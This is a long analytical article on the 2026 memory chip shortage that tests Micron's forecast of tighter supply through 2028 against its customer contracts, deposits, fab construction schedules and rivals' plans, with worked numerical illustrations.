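Each year the fill rate falls to about 0.94 (1.22 ÷ 1.30) of its previous value. Makers ship almost 50% more memory in 2028 than in 2026, but customers receive a smaller share of what they want.

To close the gap by 2028, either supply would have to grow by about 45% a year, roughly twice the 22% that Micron expects, or demand growth would have to fall to about 9% a year. A new fab started now would come too late to provide the extra supply. If the 2026 shortage was as large as in the illustration, Mehrotra can therefore be fairly confident that planned factories alone will not restore balance by 2028.

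His forecast that the shortage will get worse has much less room for error. If demand grows by 20% a year instead of 30%, the fill rate rises from 80% to about 83% by 2028. Memory would still be scarce, but slightly less so than in 2026, so the forecast would be wrong. Demand would only have to grow a little more slowly than supply, which could happen while AI companies were still building data centers.

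### What customers say they want

On its December 2025 call, Micron said it could supply only half to two-thirds of what key customers wanted, according to Statementdog. In August 2026 it said that data centers wanted about 50% more memory than it could ship. Kota Nosaka estimated in late November that customers were receiving about half of the DRAM they requested, EconoTimes reported.

The August and November statements describe different amounts, though they sound alike. Customers who want 50% more than Micron can ship receive two-thirds of what they want. If they receive only half, their demand is 100% more than Micron can ship.

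The 67% figure from August is for data centers and the 50% figure from November is for DRAM, so they do not show that the fill rate fell over those three months. Both also fall within the range Micron gave in December 2025. Together, the statements suggest a severe shortage throughout the year, but they are too imprecise to show whether it was getting worse.

They do imply a larger gap than the 80% fill rate in the illustration. If customers were receiving two-thirds of what they wanted in 2026, and supply grows by 22% a year, demand would have to stay roughly flat for two years for supply to catch up. If they were receiving half, demand would have to fall by about 14% a year.

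These calculations assume that every request is real demand, but buyers who expect a maker to ration its output have good reason to ask for more than they need. Suppose a maker has 100 units to divide among ten customers who need 12 each. The true fill rate is 83%. If each customer asks for 20 instead, requests total 200 and everyone gets half, or 10 units. The reported fill rate falls to 50%, although actual need hasn't changed. A customer who asked for 12 while the others asked for 20 would receive only about six. Each customer therefore has to exaggerate to avoid losing out, even though none of them gains when they all do it.

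Customers can also send the same request to several makers. A PC company that needs 100 units might ask Samsung, SK hynix and Micron for 100 each, intending to cancel whatever it doesn't need. This is easier with standard modules than with HBM, which customers have to approve for each processor. Duplicate requests are more tempting because processor designers all depend on the same few memory suppliers. Sadana pointed out in September that more than 20 companies design processors, while only a handful make DRAM, down from more than 20 in the early 1990s.

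Long lead times inflate outstanding orders even when buyers order only what they need. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes servers, has reported lead times of more than 40 weeks, according to EconoTimes. A buyer that steadily uses ten units of memory a week needs 100 units on order when delivery takes ten weeks, and 400 when it takes 40.

Inflated requests can disappear quickly. If the ten customers hear that memory is becoming easier to buy and go back to asking for 12 units each, the reported fill rate rises from 50% to 83% without any extra output. If they have also built up stocks, they may ask for less than 12 for a while. Demand for Micron's memory could then fall sharply even if the machines using it were as busy as before. Demand also fell sharply in 2022, after customers had overbought.

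It is unclear how much of the demand in 2026 was of this kind. Customers paid high prices for the memory they received, which shows that the shortage was real but not how large it was. An unmet request costs a buyer nothing, so it is weak evidence of how much the buyer would take if Micron could deliver it all. A contract that obliges the customer to pay for agreed volumes is much better evidence.

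## How Micron's 2027 output was committed in advance

On the September 2026 call, Mehrotra said that customers had committed to more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output and that most of its talks with customers now concerned 2028, as Swain reported. How strongly these commitments support the demand forecast depends on what the buyers have promised, and Micron has given details for only part of the 75%.

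### What the 75% includes

鲍 writes in the headline that Micron has "sold" 75% of its 2027 capacity, but in the text says only that customers have committed to it. Micron has not yet made most of this memory and will negotiate the price of much of it closer to delivery.

Micron also said on the September call that it had signed 26 strategic customer agreements (SCAs), its name for multiyear supply contracts, and had agreed terms for most of its 2027 HBM. The 75% should already include any memory due in 2027 under these deals. The SCAs and HBM deals also overlap, because Micron told analysts in June that its SCAs with hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, include HBM where the customer needs it.

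SCAs probably account for less than half of the committed output. Micron expected the 26 agreements to cover a little over 35% of its revenue through 2030. If they cover the same share of its 2027 output, about 40 of the 75 percentage points of committed output come from other deals, such as one-year HBM contracts and ordinary supply agreements. This estimate is rough because revenue share can differ from output share, and coverage may vary from year to year. But it suggests that the strict terms of the SCAs, which Micron's executives talk about most, don't apply to much of what customers have committed to buy.

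Mehrotra did not say whether the 75% was measured in bits or dollars, or how much of the committed volume already had an agreed price. He was still giving the figure as 75% in November, according to 권.

Selling HBM a year ahead was already normal. On the June call with analysts, Harlan Sur of J.P. Morgan recalled that Micron had said in September 2025 that its HBM was booked through 2026. In 2026, customers began making early commitments for most of Micron's other memory too. According to the note *Revenue and Customer Contract Liabilities* in the company's fiscal 2025 accounts, substantially all of its customer contracts were short-term, with payment due soon after delivery.

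### How a strategic customer agreement works

Most SCAs run for five years, from the start of 2026 to the end of 2030, according to Micron's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, a transcript of the June earnings call. Agreements with automotive customers generally run for three years. The contracts are take-or-pay, so the customer must pay for the volume set for each year even if it no longer wants the memory. Sadana said that SCAs "cannot be canceled".

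In most of the large agreements, Micron and the customer negotiate the price every quarter according to market conditions, between a floor and a ceiling. For existing products, the large agreements signed by June generally set the ceiling at the market price in the second quarter of 2026.

As a made-up example, suppose a customer agrees to buy 1,000 memory modules a year, with a price floor of $50 and a ceiling of $100.

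| Market price | Price the customer pays | Owed for the year |
|---|---|---|
| $130 | $100 | $100,000 |
| $70 | about $70 | about $70,000 |
| $30 | $50 | $50,000 |

If the market price falls to $30 and the customer needs only 600 modules, it still owes $50,000, or about $83 for each module it can use. The price floor and fixed volume protect Micron in a glut, and the price ceiling protects the customer in a shortage.

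By September, about three-quarters of the revenue Micron expected from its SCAs had a defined pricing method, usually a floor and a ceiling. For the other quarter, 鲍 reported, Micron and its customers will periodically negotiate a price based on the market, so those customers have promised to buy a certain amount of memory without knowing what it will cost.

The ceilings may also matter less over time, because they apply to existing products and Micron can negotiate a premium for new ones, such as the next generations of server memory and HBM. By 2029 a customer may mostly want products that did not exist when it signed.

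Micron has not disclosed its floor prices, but it said that even at those prices its gross margin would be well above the peak of any past cycle. On the June call, Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen put that earlier peak at about 62% and suggested that it implied a floor of about $700 for a server memory module then selling for $1,500. Mehrotra would not discuss specific prices but repeated the claim about margins.

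Micron's own gross margin gives a similar estimate. It was 85% in the quarter to 28 May 2026, so memory that sold for $100 cost about $15 to make. At that cost, the price would have to fall to about $40 before the margin dropped to 62%, and a floor of $50 would leave a margin of 70%. Micron's statement about its margins could therefore be true even if the floor were only half of the spring 2026 price. The floors protect Micron from losses like those of 2023, but its revenue could still fall a long way.

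### What the $150 billion means

Remaining performance obligations (RPO) measure contracted sales that a company has not yet delivered. Micron's RPO was about $150 billion by the end of September. For SCAs, Micron calculates RPO from the minimum volume and the minimum price. In the example with 1,000 modules, each remaining year would add $50,000 to RPO even if the customer was paying $100 a module. S&P Global (2026) therefore described the June total of $100 billion as the minimum revenue that Micron could enforce under the contracts.

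The figure includes only agreements with a fixed price or a price range. In June it covered 14 of the 16 SCAs that Micron had signed, presumably because the other two left prices entirely to the market.

On the June call, Timothy Arcuri of UBS pointed out that the agreements' minimum revenue of $100 billion over five years was only about $20 billion a year. Micron had just told investors to expect $50 billion of revenue in a single quarter. Mehrotra replied that actual revenue under the agreements would be much higher than the minimum.

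The September figures give another rough estimate of the floor. Micron's guidance for the quarter to 3 December equalled about $246 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level through 2030, 35% of the total would be about $366 billion. Three-quarters of that, or $274 billion, would come from SCAs with defined pricing. RPO of $150 billion is 55% of the $274 billion, so the minimum was probably around half of what Micron would earn at autumn 2026 prices, close to the estimate based on its margins. The ratio would be lower if contracted volumes grew over the period.

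### Deposits and default

SCA customers also pay deposits in advance. In June Micron expected $22 billion of deposits and related commitments under the first 16 agreements. About $18 billion was cash, and the rest was letters of credit, which oblige a bank to pay if the customer does not. Most of the cash was still to come. Mark Murphy said Micron had received only around half a billion dollars in the quarter to 28 May and expected about $10 billion more in the next quarter.

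These deposits are separate from payment for the memory. Micron can spend the cash as it likes, but has to return it on an agreed schedule, mostly in the second half of the contract. It therefore doesn't count the deposits as revenue or free cash flow.

If a customer fails to buy the agreed volume at the agreed price, Micron can deduct money from the deposit. Sadana called this "one available remedy, but not the only available remedy" and said the customer would remain liable for its purchases. He did not say what the other remedies were.

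Fortune reported that customers who withdraw do not get their money back, and it described the four largest SCA customers as hyperscalers. On the June calls, Micron said only that it had the right to reduce a deposit and that its customers included "some hyperscalers", which it did not name.

By September, deposits and related commitments had reached $32 billion, or 21% of RPO. For the other 79%, Micron depends on its customers' ability to pay and its own willingness to pursue them if they don't. Coverage should improve in the first years, since deliveries reduce the amount outstanding while Micron keeps most of the deposits. If Micron delivered the $150 billion evenly through 2030 and had returned none of the deposits by the end of 2028, the deposits would cover about 45% of what remained at that point.

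### From one agreement to 26

Micron announced its first five-year SCA on its March 2026 call and had 16 by late June. Micron (2026) put the agreements in the headline of its June results release but gave none of their terms there, so most of what is publicly known about them comes from executives' remarks on calls.

| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SCAs signed | 16 | 26 |
| RPO | about $100 billion | about $150 billion |
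| Deposits and related commitments | $22 billion | $32 billion |
| Expected share of Micron's revenue | about 25% | more than 35% |
| Longest agreements run to | 2030 | 2031 |

The number of agreements is a poor guide to their importance. The first 16 were with four very large customers, three medium-sized ones and nine smaller automotive companies. The agreements Micron had signed by 28 May, mainly small automotive ones, accounted for just over $5 billion of RPO, so almost all of the $100 billion came from contracts signed in the next four weeks.

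The $50 billion increase in RPO over the summer is hard to interpret. RPO rises when Micron signs contracts and falls when it delivers memory under them, so the increase understates the value of new business. But new agreements also set higher prices than the early ones, so RPO can grow faster than the amount of memory under contract.

In June the 16 agreements covered about 20% of Micron's DRAM volume and a third of its NAND volume over their term. Micron aims for SCAs to make up at least half of its revenue. Some customers want supply beyond 2030, and by September Micron had signed SCAs that run into 2031 and extended two existing agreements by a year.

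### What is left for everyone else

When a maker serves some customers in full during a shortage, the others bear all of it. As an illustration, suppose Micron's output is 100 units, customers request 133 and Micron has committed 75. It can meet 75% of all requests. But once it has delivered the committed 75, the remaining requests for 58 units compete for 25, a fill rate of 43%. In general:

fill rate for uncommitted requests = (output − committed) ÷ (requests − committed)

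| Total requests | Overall fill rate | Fill rate for uncommitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| 133 | 75% | 43% |
| 150 | 67% | 33% |
| 200 | 50% | 20% |

The second and third rows use the fill rates that Micron gave for data centers in August and for DRAM in November. If the November figure applied to all of Micron's memory and every request was real, Micron would fill only a fifth of uncommitted demand. Duplicate and inflated orders probably make the actual shortage less severe, especially since buyers without contracts have the most reason to exaggerate.

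Commitments also make the uncommitted part of the market more volatile. If total requests fell by 10%, from 133 to 120, the overall fill rate would rise from 75% to 83%. The fill rate for uncommitted requests would rise more, from 43% to 56%, because all of the reduction would come from that group. An increase in requests would be just as concentrated. Spot and short-term contract prices could therefore swing widely after a small change in total demand.

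Buyers without contracts also compete with contracted buyers for the uncommitted supply. Sadana said that customers wanted more memory than their SCAs include, and that Micron spent a lot of time in negotiations explaining that it could not offer more. If contracted buyers requested 20 of the 58 units sought from the uncommitted supply, and Micron divided the 25 available units in proportion to requests, contracted buyers would receive 88% of all the memory they wanted, including their contracted supply. The other buyers would receive 43%.

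Micron meets a larger share of some customers' demand than others'. Asked in June what share of demand it could meet by the end of 2028, Sadana said there was no single percentage. A carmaker that could build only 50% or 70% of its vehicles would face a catastrophe, so Micron tries to limit shortages for automotive, defense, aerospace and medical customers. It was supplying some other customers with "a fraction of what they want". A small company in a protected industry may therefore get more of the memory it needs than a much larger PC or phone maker without a contract.

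Buyers that Micron turns away can try its competitors, which may have more uncommitted memory. Android Authority (December 2026) reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* that the market researcher IDC estimates supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. In the illustration, if makers had committed 50 units instead of 75, the fill rate for the other requests would be 60%. IDC's estimate is not directly comparable with Micron's 75% because it covers the whole industry and describes capacity already taken in late 2026.

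Some buyers have responded by using less memory. Cloud providers and computer makers have moved some servers from 96 GB and 128 GB modules to 32 GB and 64 GB ones since the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce research cited by Swain. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research advised technology chiefs to choose carefully which equipment to upgrade and which to keep longer. These measures reduce requests for memory, but a company that postpones an upgrade may still want the memory later.

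### How far the contracts support the forecast

Duplicate requests can inflate apparent demand, but SCAs are take-or-pay contracts, and a customer would be reckless to sign three of them for the same memory. The volumes in the SCAs are therefore much more likely than ordinary requests to reflect real plans.

But commitments for 75% of output do not show that memory will be scarce in 2027, which would require customers to want more than 100%. For Mehrotra's forecast to be right, the gap between demand and supply must also be much wider than in 2026. Sadana's remark that customers would have signed for more is better evidence of a gap, because it suggests they were willing to accept binding obligations for memory that Micron could not supply. He gave no figure for this extra demand, though, and a seller in negotiations has an interest in stressing how little it has left.

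Contracts for later years are also weaker evidence of what customers expect than their length suggests. A customer may commit to buying memory in 2028 even if it expects memory to be plentiful by then, because running out would be much worse than buying too much. If a surplus would cost it $20 million and a shortage would leave $100 million of equipment idle, signing makes sense whenever it thinks the chance of a shortage is more than one in six.

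Supply could also exceed demand even if every customer kept its contract. If customers needed only 90 units in the illustration, Micron would still deliver the 75 it had committed, but buyers would want only 15 of the other 25. Prices for uncommitted memory would fall. Customers with too much contracted memory would also have reason to order less from other makers, which would spread the surplus. Mehrotra's forecast of tighter supply would then be wrong, although take-or-pay terms would protect much of Micron's income.

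How well the agreements protect Micron depends on the finances of companies that are spending heavily on AI, partly with borrowed money. Micron's largest SCA customers include data center operators, and a fall in AI spending would affect several of them at once, so the 26 agreements spread the risk less than they appear to. Micron might also renegotiate with a struggling customer instead of suing, since Micron depends on a few large customers and will want to sell to them again.

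The agreements have a cost for Micron even if demand stays strong. Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, thinks the price ceilings may limit its gains. If the market price of a module is $130 and the ceiling is $100, Micron receives 23% less for each module sold under the ceiling. If a quarter of its output were under such ceilings, its average price would be about 6% lower. In June, Micron expected that 40% of its revenue would have fixed prices or ceilings near spring 2026 levels once it had signed all its planned SCAs. At that share, its average price would be about 9% lower.

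These costs are largest if Mehrotra is right. A maker that was certain of a much worse shortage in 2027 and 2028 could have waited and sold more of its memory at market prices. Micron instead accepted price ceilings through 2030 in return for price floors, fixed volumes and deposits. It did so partly because it needed assurance of demand before spending tens of billions of dollars on factories. But its willingness to give up some of the gains from a longer shortage suggests that it also took the risk of a downturn seriously.

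## Micron's new factories and when they will produce

A fab takes years to build and then more than a year to fill with working machines. Most of the memory sold in 2027 will therefore come from buildings that already stood in 2026, however much Micron and its rivals spend. Several of Micron's new sites will produce their first wafers only a few months before Mehrotra's forecast ends in December 2028, or after it ends.

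### From decision to first wafers

The industry calls a fab on open land a greenfield project. The times below are rough, vary between countries and partly overlap.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Site, permits and power supply | a few months to more than three years |
| Building and cleanroom | one and a half to three years |
| Installing enough machines to start | six to twelve months |
| Processing the first wafers | about three months |
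| Customer qualification | three to nine months |
| Ramp to full output | one to two years or more |

Permits can take longer than any other step. Micron chose a site in Clay, near Syracuse, New York, in October 2022. By September 2025, it had finished only the initial phases of the environmental impact study and was still working with state and federal authorities towards preparing the ground. Micron broke ground in January 2026 and poured the first concrete on 9 July. *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* (Chen, 2026) calls the July event the groundbreaking. Micron expects the first wafers in 2030, more than seven years after it chose the site.

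A memory chip factory needs foundations that keep vibration away from the machines, a cleanroom with constantly filtered air, and its own supply of very pure water, gases and chemicals. Once the building is ready, workers install hundreds of machines. The hardest to get are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Micron told investors in June that it had signed a multiyear supply agreement with ASML.

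Increasing the supply of blank wafers can also require a factory expansion. In July, Micron took a $500 million position in the only American plant that makes 300-millimeter wafers, in Sherman, Texas, and signed a 10-year supply deal, according to *Micron lifts U.S. spending to $250 billion* (James, 2026). GlobalWafers, which runs the plant, had said publicly that it would expand there only if it had financing and a long-term contract.

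Once the machines work, engineers run the first wafers, find out why chips fail and adjust the process. Large customers also test chips from a new fab before accepting them, even when another fab already makes the same design, because a small difference in the process can cause failures after months of use. Testing takes longest for HBM and chips for cars.

Micron can save years by expanding a site it already has or buying an existing fab. It began extending its Hiroshima fab in the summer of 2026 and expects output in late 2028, about two and a half years later. It bought an existing fab at Tongluo in Taiwan and expects to ship meaningful volumes from it about a year after the purchase.

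### Why the first wafers bring little relief

As Mehrotra said in September, a new fab needs several quarters after its first wafers to produce much. A company usually starts production before all its machines are installed. It runs a small part of the line, proves that the process works and then adds machines in stages, so a new fab begins with few wafers and a low yield.

The next table uses invented figures for a fab that produces its first wafers at the start of July 2027. Usable output is the number of wafers multiplied by the yield, both relative to a finished, mature fab.

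| Quarter | Wafers | Yield | Usable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2027 | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Fourth quarter 2027 | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| First quarter 2028 | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| Second quarter 2028 | 35% | 85% | 30% |
| Third quarter 2028 | 50% | 92% | 46% |
| Fourth quarter 2028 | 65% | 95% | 62% |

This fab produces 2% of its full annual output in 2027 and 38% in 2028. If it would eventually add 15% to Micron's DRAM output, it adds 0.3% in 2027 and almost 6% in 2028. Micron makes about a fifth of the world's DRAM, so the fab raises world output by a little over 1% in 2028. Buyers would hardly notice that increase, because Micron expects the market's supply to grow by more than 20% a year anyway.

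The actual ramp could be faster, since memory makers copy a process that already works in another fab. It could also be slower if machines arrive late or customers take longer to approve the chips. Shipments come later still, because the wafers must first be cut into chips, which are then packaged and tested.

If the same fab produces its first wafers one quarter later, its 2028 output falls from 38% of a full year's output to 24%, so even small changes to Micron's Idaho schedule matter. In September 2025 Micron expected the first wafers from its new Idaho fab in the second half of 2027, and by December it had moved the date up to mid-2027, MarketBeat reported. It has kept to that date since.

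New fabs also do little to lower costs at first. Micron expects its average DRAM cost per bit to rise from its mid-2026 level, partly because of the greenfield capacity and partly because newer products are more complex.

### What the spending buys

Micron raised its plans for capital expenditure several times in less than a year.

| Date of statement | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | about $20 billion | – |
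| March 2026 | more than $25 billion | more than $35 billion (implied) |
| Mid-September 2026 | – | more than $45 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | – | more than $50 billion (implied) |

The last figure follows from Micron's guidance of about $25 billion for the first half of fiscal 2027, which ends around the start of March, and more for the second half. It is at least $5 billion above the "more than $45 billion" Sadana mentioned two weeks earlier, but both figures could describe the same plan, since "more than $45 billion" has no upper limit.

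Mark Murphy said long-term contracts had made future demand clear enough to justify putting most of the increase in capital spending into buildings, and that greenfield fabs need a very long lead time, according to 钛媒体's *美光科技：2027财年上半年资本支出约为250亿美元，下半年将更高*. Construction spending in early 2027 will yield no memory until late 2028 at best, whereas machines bought for a finished cleanroom can produce it within a year.

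If Micron's spending rises from $25 billion in fiscal 2026 to $50 billion in fiscal 2027, and 60% of the increase goes to buildings, $10 billion of the increase is still left for additional machines and other uses. The machines could raise output in existing fabs during 2027 and 2028, as long as the fabs have the floor space.

The plan for the United States covers a much longer period. Chen reported that on 9 July 2026 Micron raised its planned American investment in fabs and technology to more than $250 billion through 2035, to support its goal of making 40% of its DRAM in the country. If all of that money was still unspent in July, it comes to about $26 billion a year, roughly half of what Micron plans to spend worldwide in fiscal 2027. *Micron's US$250 billion memory push sharpens three-way race* (Hsiao, 2026) calls the plan a bet on where memory will be manufactured. The location matters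 little to a buyer who needs memory in 2028, and fabs that open in the 2030s will be too late to help.

### Site by site

Micron and the press use several milestones for new fabs, so two sites with the same date can be at very different stages. "Equipment move-in" comes months before "first wafer output", which comes months before "meaningful product shipments". The dates below come from Micron's September call, in 鲍's translation. The transcript *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call* gives the same dates for Idaho and Tongluo in English, so Micron did not change them over the summer.

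| Site | Latest date | Effect in 2027 | Effect in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongluo, Taiwan: existing fab | meaningful shipments in mid-2027 | some, in the second half | yes |
| Idaho: first fab (ID1) | first wafers in mid-2027 | very little | yes, growing through the year |
| Singapore: HBM packaging | first output in early 2027 | more HBM, but no extra wafers | more HBM, but no extra wafers |
| Singapore: NAND fab | first output in the second half of 2028 | none | very little |
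| Hiroshima, Japan: DRAM extension | first output in late 2028 | none | almost none |
| Idaho: second fab (ID2) | first wafers in late 2028 | none | almost none |
| New York: first fab | first wafers in 2030 | none | none |

Tongluo will probably help buyers before Idaho does. Both have mid-2027 dates, but Micron is promising shipments from Tongluo and only wafers from Idaho. The existing Tongluo fab has about 300,000 square feet, and in June Micron expected useful shipments about a quarter earlier than it had before. Micron has also started building a second cleanroom of similar size there, with room for EUV machines. If construction takes as long as in Hiroshima, it won't produce anything before late 2028.

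The packaging plant in Singapore will stack and connect chips made at other plants, so it removes one limit on HBM output but doesn't add any wafers. Because of the HBM trade ratio, it could even reduce the total number of bits Micron ships.

Micron is spending ¥1.5 trillion (about $9.3 billion) in Hiroshima, mainly to make more advanced memory such as HBM, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Micron breaks ground on Hiroshima expansion to boost AI memory chip production*. EconoTimes reported that Micron plans to move machines in from the second half of 2028 and add capacity in phases afterward. The company expects the first output by the end of that year. A wafer takes about three months to process, so to meet that date the first machines have to arrive early in the half-year and work almost immediately. A delay of a few months would push the first output into 2029 but hardly change the 2028 supply,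 because so little was due that year.

Micron also said on the September call that the Hiroshima extension would support the move to new manufacturing nodes. A newer node usually has more processing steps, so it needs more machines for each wafer. If a new node puts 20% more bits on a wafer but needs 10% more floor space per wafer, a full fab gains only about 9% in bits (1.20 ÷ 1.10). With an extension, Micron can install the extra machines and keep the number of wafers steady. Some of the new floor space will therefore maintain the current number of wafers rather than add to it.

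The next nodes are also Micron's main way to increase output in 2028 without new buildings. At a webinar on 21 October 2026, its technology chief, Scott DeBoer, said Micron plans to ramp up both its next DRAM node and its next NAND generation, G11, in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets*. As with a new fab, most of the added output will come several quarters later.

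Micron's fab in Manassas, Virginia, is already adding output. It has started making DDR4, an older type of DRAM, on a more modern node than before. This will help makers of cars and of industrial, medical and defense equipment, who keep the same designs for many years, but not AI data centers, which need newer memory.

Only Tongluo and the first Idaho fab are likely to add many wafers before the end of 2028. The second Idaho fab, Hiroshima and the Singapore NAND fab will add significant output in 2029, and New York in the next decade. This fits Mehrotra's remark in June that supply would improve gradually in 2028, since the first Idaho fab should be past the slowest stage of its production ramp by the second half of that year.

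### Samsung, SK hynix and CXMT

Micron's rivals make about four-fifths of the world's DRAM, so their fabs will affect the forecast more than Micron's. The plans below are as announced by early 2026, and makers have often brought production dates forward during this shortage.

SK hynix is the furthest ahead. It opened the cleanroom of its M15X fab in Cheongju in the autumn of 2025 and intended it mainly for HBM, so M15X can add output in both 2027 and 2028. In February 2025 it also started building the first fab at a much larger site in Yongin. It planned to finish this fab in May 2027 and later moved the opening of the first cleanroom up by about three months. It must then install machines and run test wafers, so Yongin can add little output in 2027 but a substantial amount in 2028.

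Samsung resumed construction of its P5 fab at Pyeongtaek in November 2025 and planned to have it running in 2028. P5 therefore cannot add to supply in 2027, and its contribution in 2028 depends on how early in the year it starts. Until then, Samsung has to rely on newer nodes and the remaining space in P4, the previous fab at the same site, to increase output. Because it is the largest DRAM maker, these steps can still add a lot of memory.

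CXMT can also raise output in 2027 and 2028, mostly of the conventional DRAM that PC and phone makers are short of. When it applied to sell shares in Shanghai in December 2025, it sought 29.5 billion yuan (about $4 billion) for production line upgrades, better DRAM technology and research. Export controls keep it from buying EUV machines and some other advanced equipment, which makes each new node harder to develop. CXMT has 9% of DRAM revenue. If its share of bits is similar, increasing its output by 30% in a year would raise industry supply by less than 3%.

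The Korean fabs are therefore the larger risk to Mehrotra's forecast. Samsung and SK hynix together have two-thirds of the DRAM market, so if each produced 10% more in 2028 than Micron expects, industry supply would be almost 7% higher, compared with the little over 1% that an entire new Micron fab added in the illustration above. Mehrotra can only estimate how quickly both companies will fill their new cleanrooms.

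### Whether makers could build faster

In June, Mehrotra blamed slow supply growth on long construction lead times around the world, a shortage of skilled tradespeople, complex regulations including permits, and the need for more energy infrastructure. New York's record supports his point about permits. The labor shortage is also plausible, since Micron alone is building two fabs in Idaho and one in New York at the same time.

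These obstacles explain why a fab takes a long time to build, but Micron chose when to start, and permits had little to do with that choice. Micron broke ground on its first new Idaho fab in September 2022, shortly before the downturn of 2023, and the fab will have taken almost five years to produce its first wafers. Micron had only begun to design the second Idaho fab by September 2025. If it had started the Hiroshima extension a year earlier and built at the same speed, the extension would produce its first wafers in late 2027 and useful amounts of memory through much of 2028. Starting late was reasonable at the time, because Micron could not have known in 2023 how much memory AI would need.

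Lack of money no longer limits Micron's expansion. In the quarter to 3 September, its operations brought in $44 billion of cash, of which $33.2 billion remained as free cash flow. It plans to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time, mainly by buying back shares, and to increase these payments from 9 December 2026. On Micron's June call with analysts, Ben Reitzes of Melius Research calculated that free cash flow of $30 billion a quarter would buy back a tenth of the company in a year. Critics can fairly ask why a company that cannot meet demand has so much cash to return. They suspect that memory makers build cautiously to keep prices high.

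A maker can have this incentive without any agreement with its rivals. Suppose the industry sells 100 units at $10 each, and one maker sells 20 of them. Suppose also that each 1% of extra supply lowers the price by about 3%, because buyers need roughly the same amount of memory at any price.

| | Industry supply | Price | The maker's sales | The maker's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody expands | 100 | $10.00 | 20 | $200 |
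| Only this maker expands by 25% | 105 | $8.64 | 25 | $216 |
| Every maker expands by 25% | 125 | $5.12 | 25 | $128 |

If only one maker increases its output by 25%, its revenue rises by 8%, which may not pay for the fab. If its rivals do the same, its revenue falls by 36%. A fab is riskier than most investments because the maker must commit the money two to five years before it learns what its rivals have built. Memory makers also remember their losses in 2023.

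The illustration leaves out a reason to expand. A maker that holds back while its rivals build receives the same lower prices without the extra sales, and may lose customers permanently. Micron's SCAs strengthen the case for building because they protect part of its revenue in a glut. Its plans to double capital expenditure in a year also make it unlikely that Micron mainly wants to keep memory scarce. However, the spending figures don't rule out that Micron is building as fast as it can at its present sites while choosing to open fewer sites than it could afford.

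The dispute over 2027 and 2028 is mostly about past decisions, because a new fab started in Asia in December 2026 and built at Hiroshima's pace would produce its first wafers around the middle of 2029, and an American one probably later. Makers can still decide how quickly to install machines in existing cleanrooms, how soon to move to new nodes and how to divide their wafers between HBM and conventional DRAM. They can also look for more buildings like the one at Tongluo, but few companies have an empty cleanroom suitable for memory, and during a shortage the owner can ask a high price.

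## The "much higher prices" remark and its critics

After the September call, many headlines quoted Mehrotra as saying that buyers would pay "much higher prices" in 2027, although price ceilings will protect some of Micron's customers that year. Gaming sites reacted badly to the remark because every large console maker had already raised its prices. The remark also matters for judging the forecast, because prices rise both in a genuine shortage and when sellers agree to hold back supply.

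### What the remark covered

VGC's *Memory maker warns shortages will get worse in 2027* (2026) reported that Micron had already sold most of the memory it expected to make in 2027, and that customers would pay "much higher prices" than in 2026. Quintet (2026) gave nearly the same account in *Micron RAM Shortage 2028*. Both quoted only those three words of Mehrotra's remark about prices, without the rest of the sentence or any question it answered. Heather (2026) used the same words in the headline of a Nintendo Wire article, *RAM shortages to worsen and drive ‘much higher prices’ in 2027*. VGC and Heather both relied on an article in The Register, so their reports are not independent evidence of what Mehrotra meant.

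"Much higher prices" could refer to Micron's HBM contracts, its new SCAs or everything it will sell in 2027, but HBM is the most likely. In the prepared remarks, as 鲍 translated them, Mehrotra said Micron had agreed terms for most of its calendar 2027 HBM at prices well above the previous year's. That statement matches the "much higher prices" remark in its year, its price comparison and its reference to memory already sold. Mehrotra also said that any SCA talks involving new prices were at higher prices, but he tied this to market conditions, not to 2027.

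If the remark means that all of Micron's customers will pay much more in 2027, it conflicts with the contracts. Many SCA customers have a ceiling near the spring 2026 market price for existing products. Micron will set many other prices closer to delivery, so Mehrotra could expect them to be higher but could not report them as agreed.

Micron did expect prices to rise for products other than HBM. Chief financial officer Mark Murphy guided to a gross margin of 86.25% for the quarter ending 3 December and said that would be the lowest quarterly margin of fiscal 2027. Micron also expected its average DRAM cost per bit to rise. If costs rise by 10%, prices have to rise by 10% to keep the margin the same.

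Average prices can also be much higher in 2027 than in 2026 without any further increases. Suppose a price starts 2026 at $100, rises by 20% each quarter to $173 and then stays there. The 2026 average is $134, so the 2027 average is 29% higher. A buyer who read the headlines in October could easily have expected a new round of price increases.

The Register, VGC and Nintendo Wire used "celebrates" in their headlines, applying the mood of the whole call to the phrase "much higher prices". Mehrotra did celebrate the year's record results, thank employees for their extraordinary efforts and announce larger bonuses for all of them. But he mentioned the HBM price increase as one item in a list of product news, adding only that it would bring HBM's margin closer to that of conventional DRAM.

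### The results behind the reaction

Micron's revenue of $54.2 billion in the quarter to 3 September was almost five times the $11.3 billion of a year earlier. In June Micron had forecast $50 billion, plus or minus $1 billion. Revenue for the full fiscal year was $133.2 billion, 3.5 times the previous record.

Higher prices account for roughly $9 billion of the $12.8 billion increase in revenue from the previous quarter, and the extra week accounts for most of the rest. DRAM prices rose by a high-teens percentage and NAND prices by about 30%. NAND brings in roughly a quarter of Micron's revenue, so Micron's average price rose by about 21%. At the previous quarter's prices, revenue would have been about $45 billion. Revenue per week also rose by about 21%, so Micron sold little more memory each week than in the previous quarter.

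Almost all of that extra money was profit, because a price increase adds nothing to the cost of making a chip. With a gross margin of 87%, Micron spends $13 to make memory that it sells for $100.

| Change in price | Sales | Cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $13 | $87 | 87% |
| Up 20% | $120 | $13 | $107 | 89% |
| Down 20% | $80 | $13 | $67 | 84% |
| Down to a third | $33 | $13 | $20 | 61% |

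A 20% price increase raises the margin by only two percentage points but gross profit by 23%. The last row uses the price fall Mehrotra described for 2023. After such a fall from its 2026 starting point, Micron would still have a margin of 61% but would lose more than three-quarters of its gross profit.

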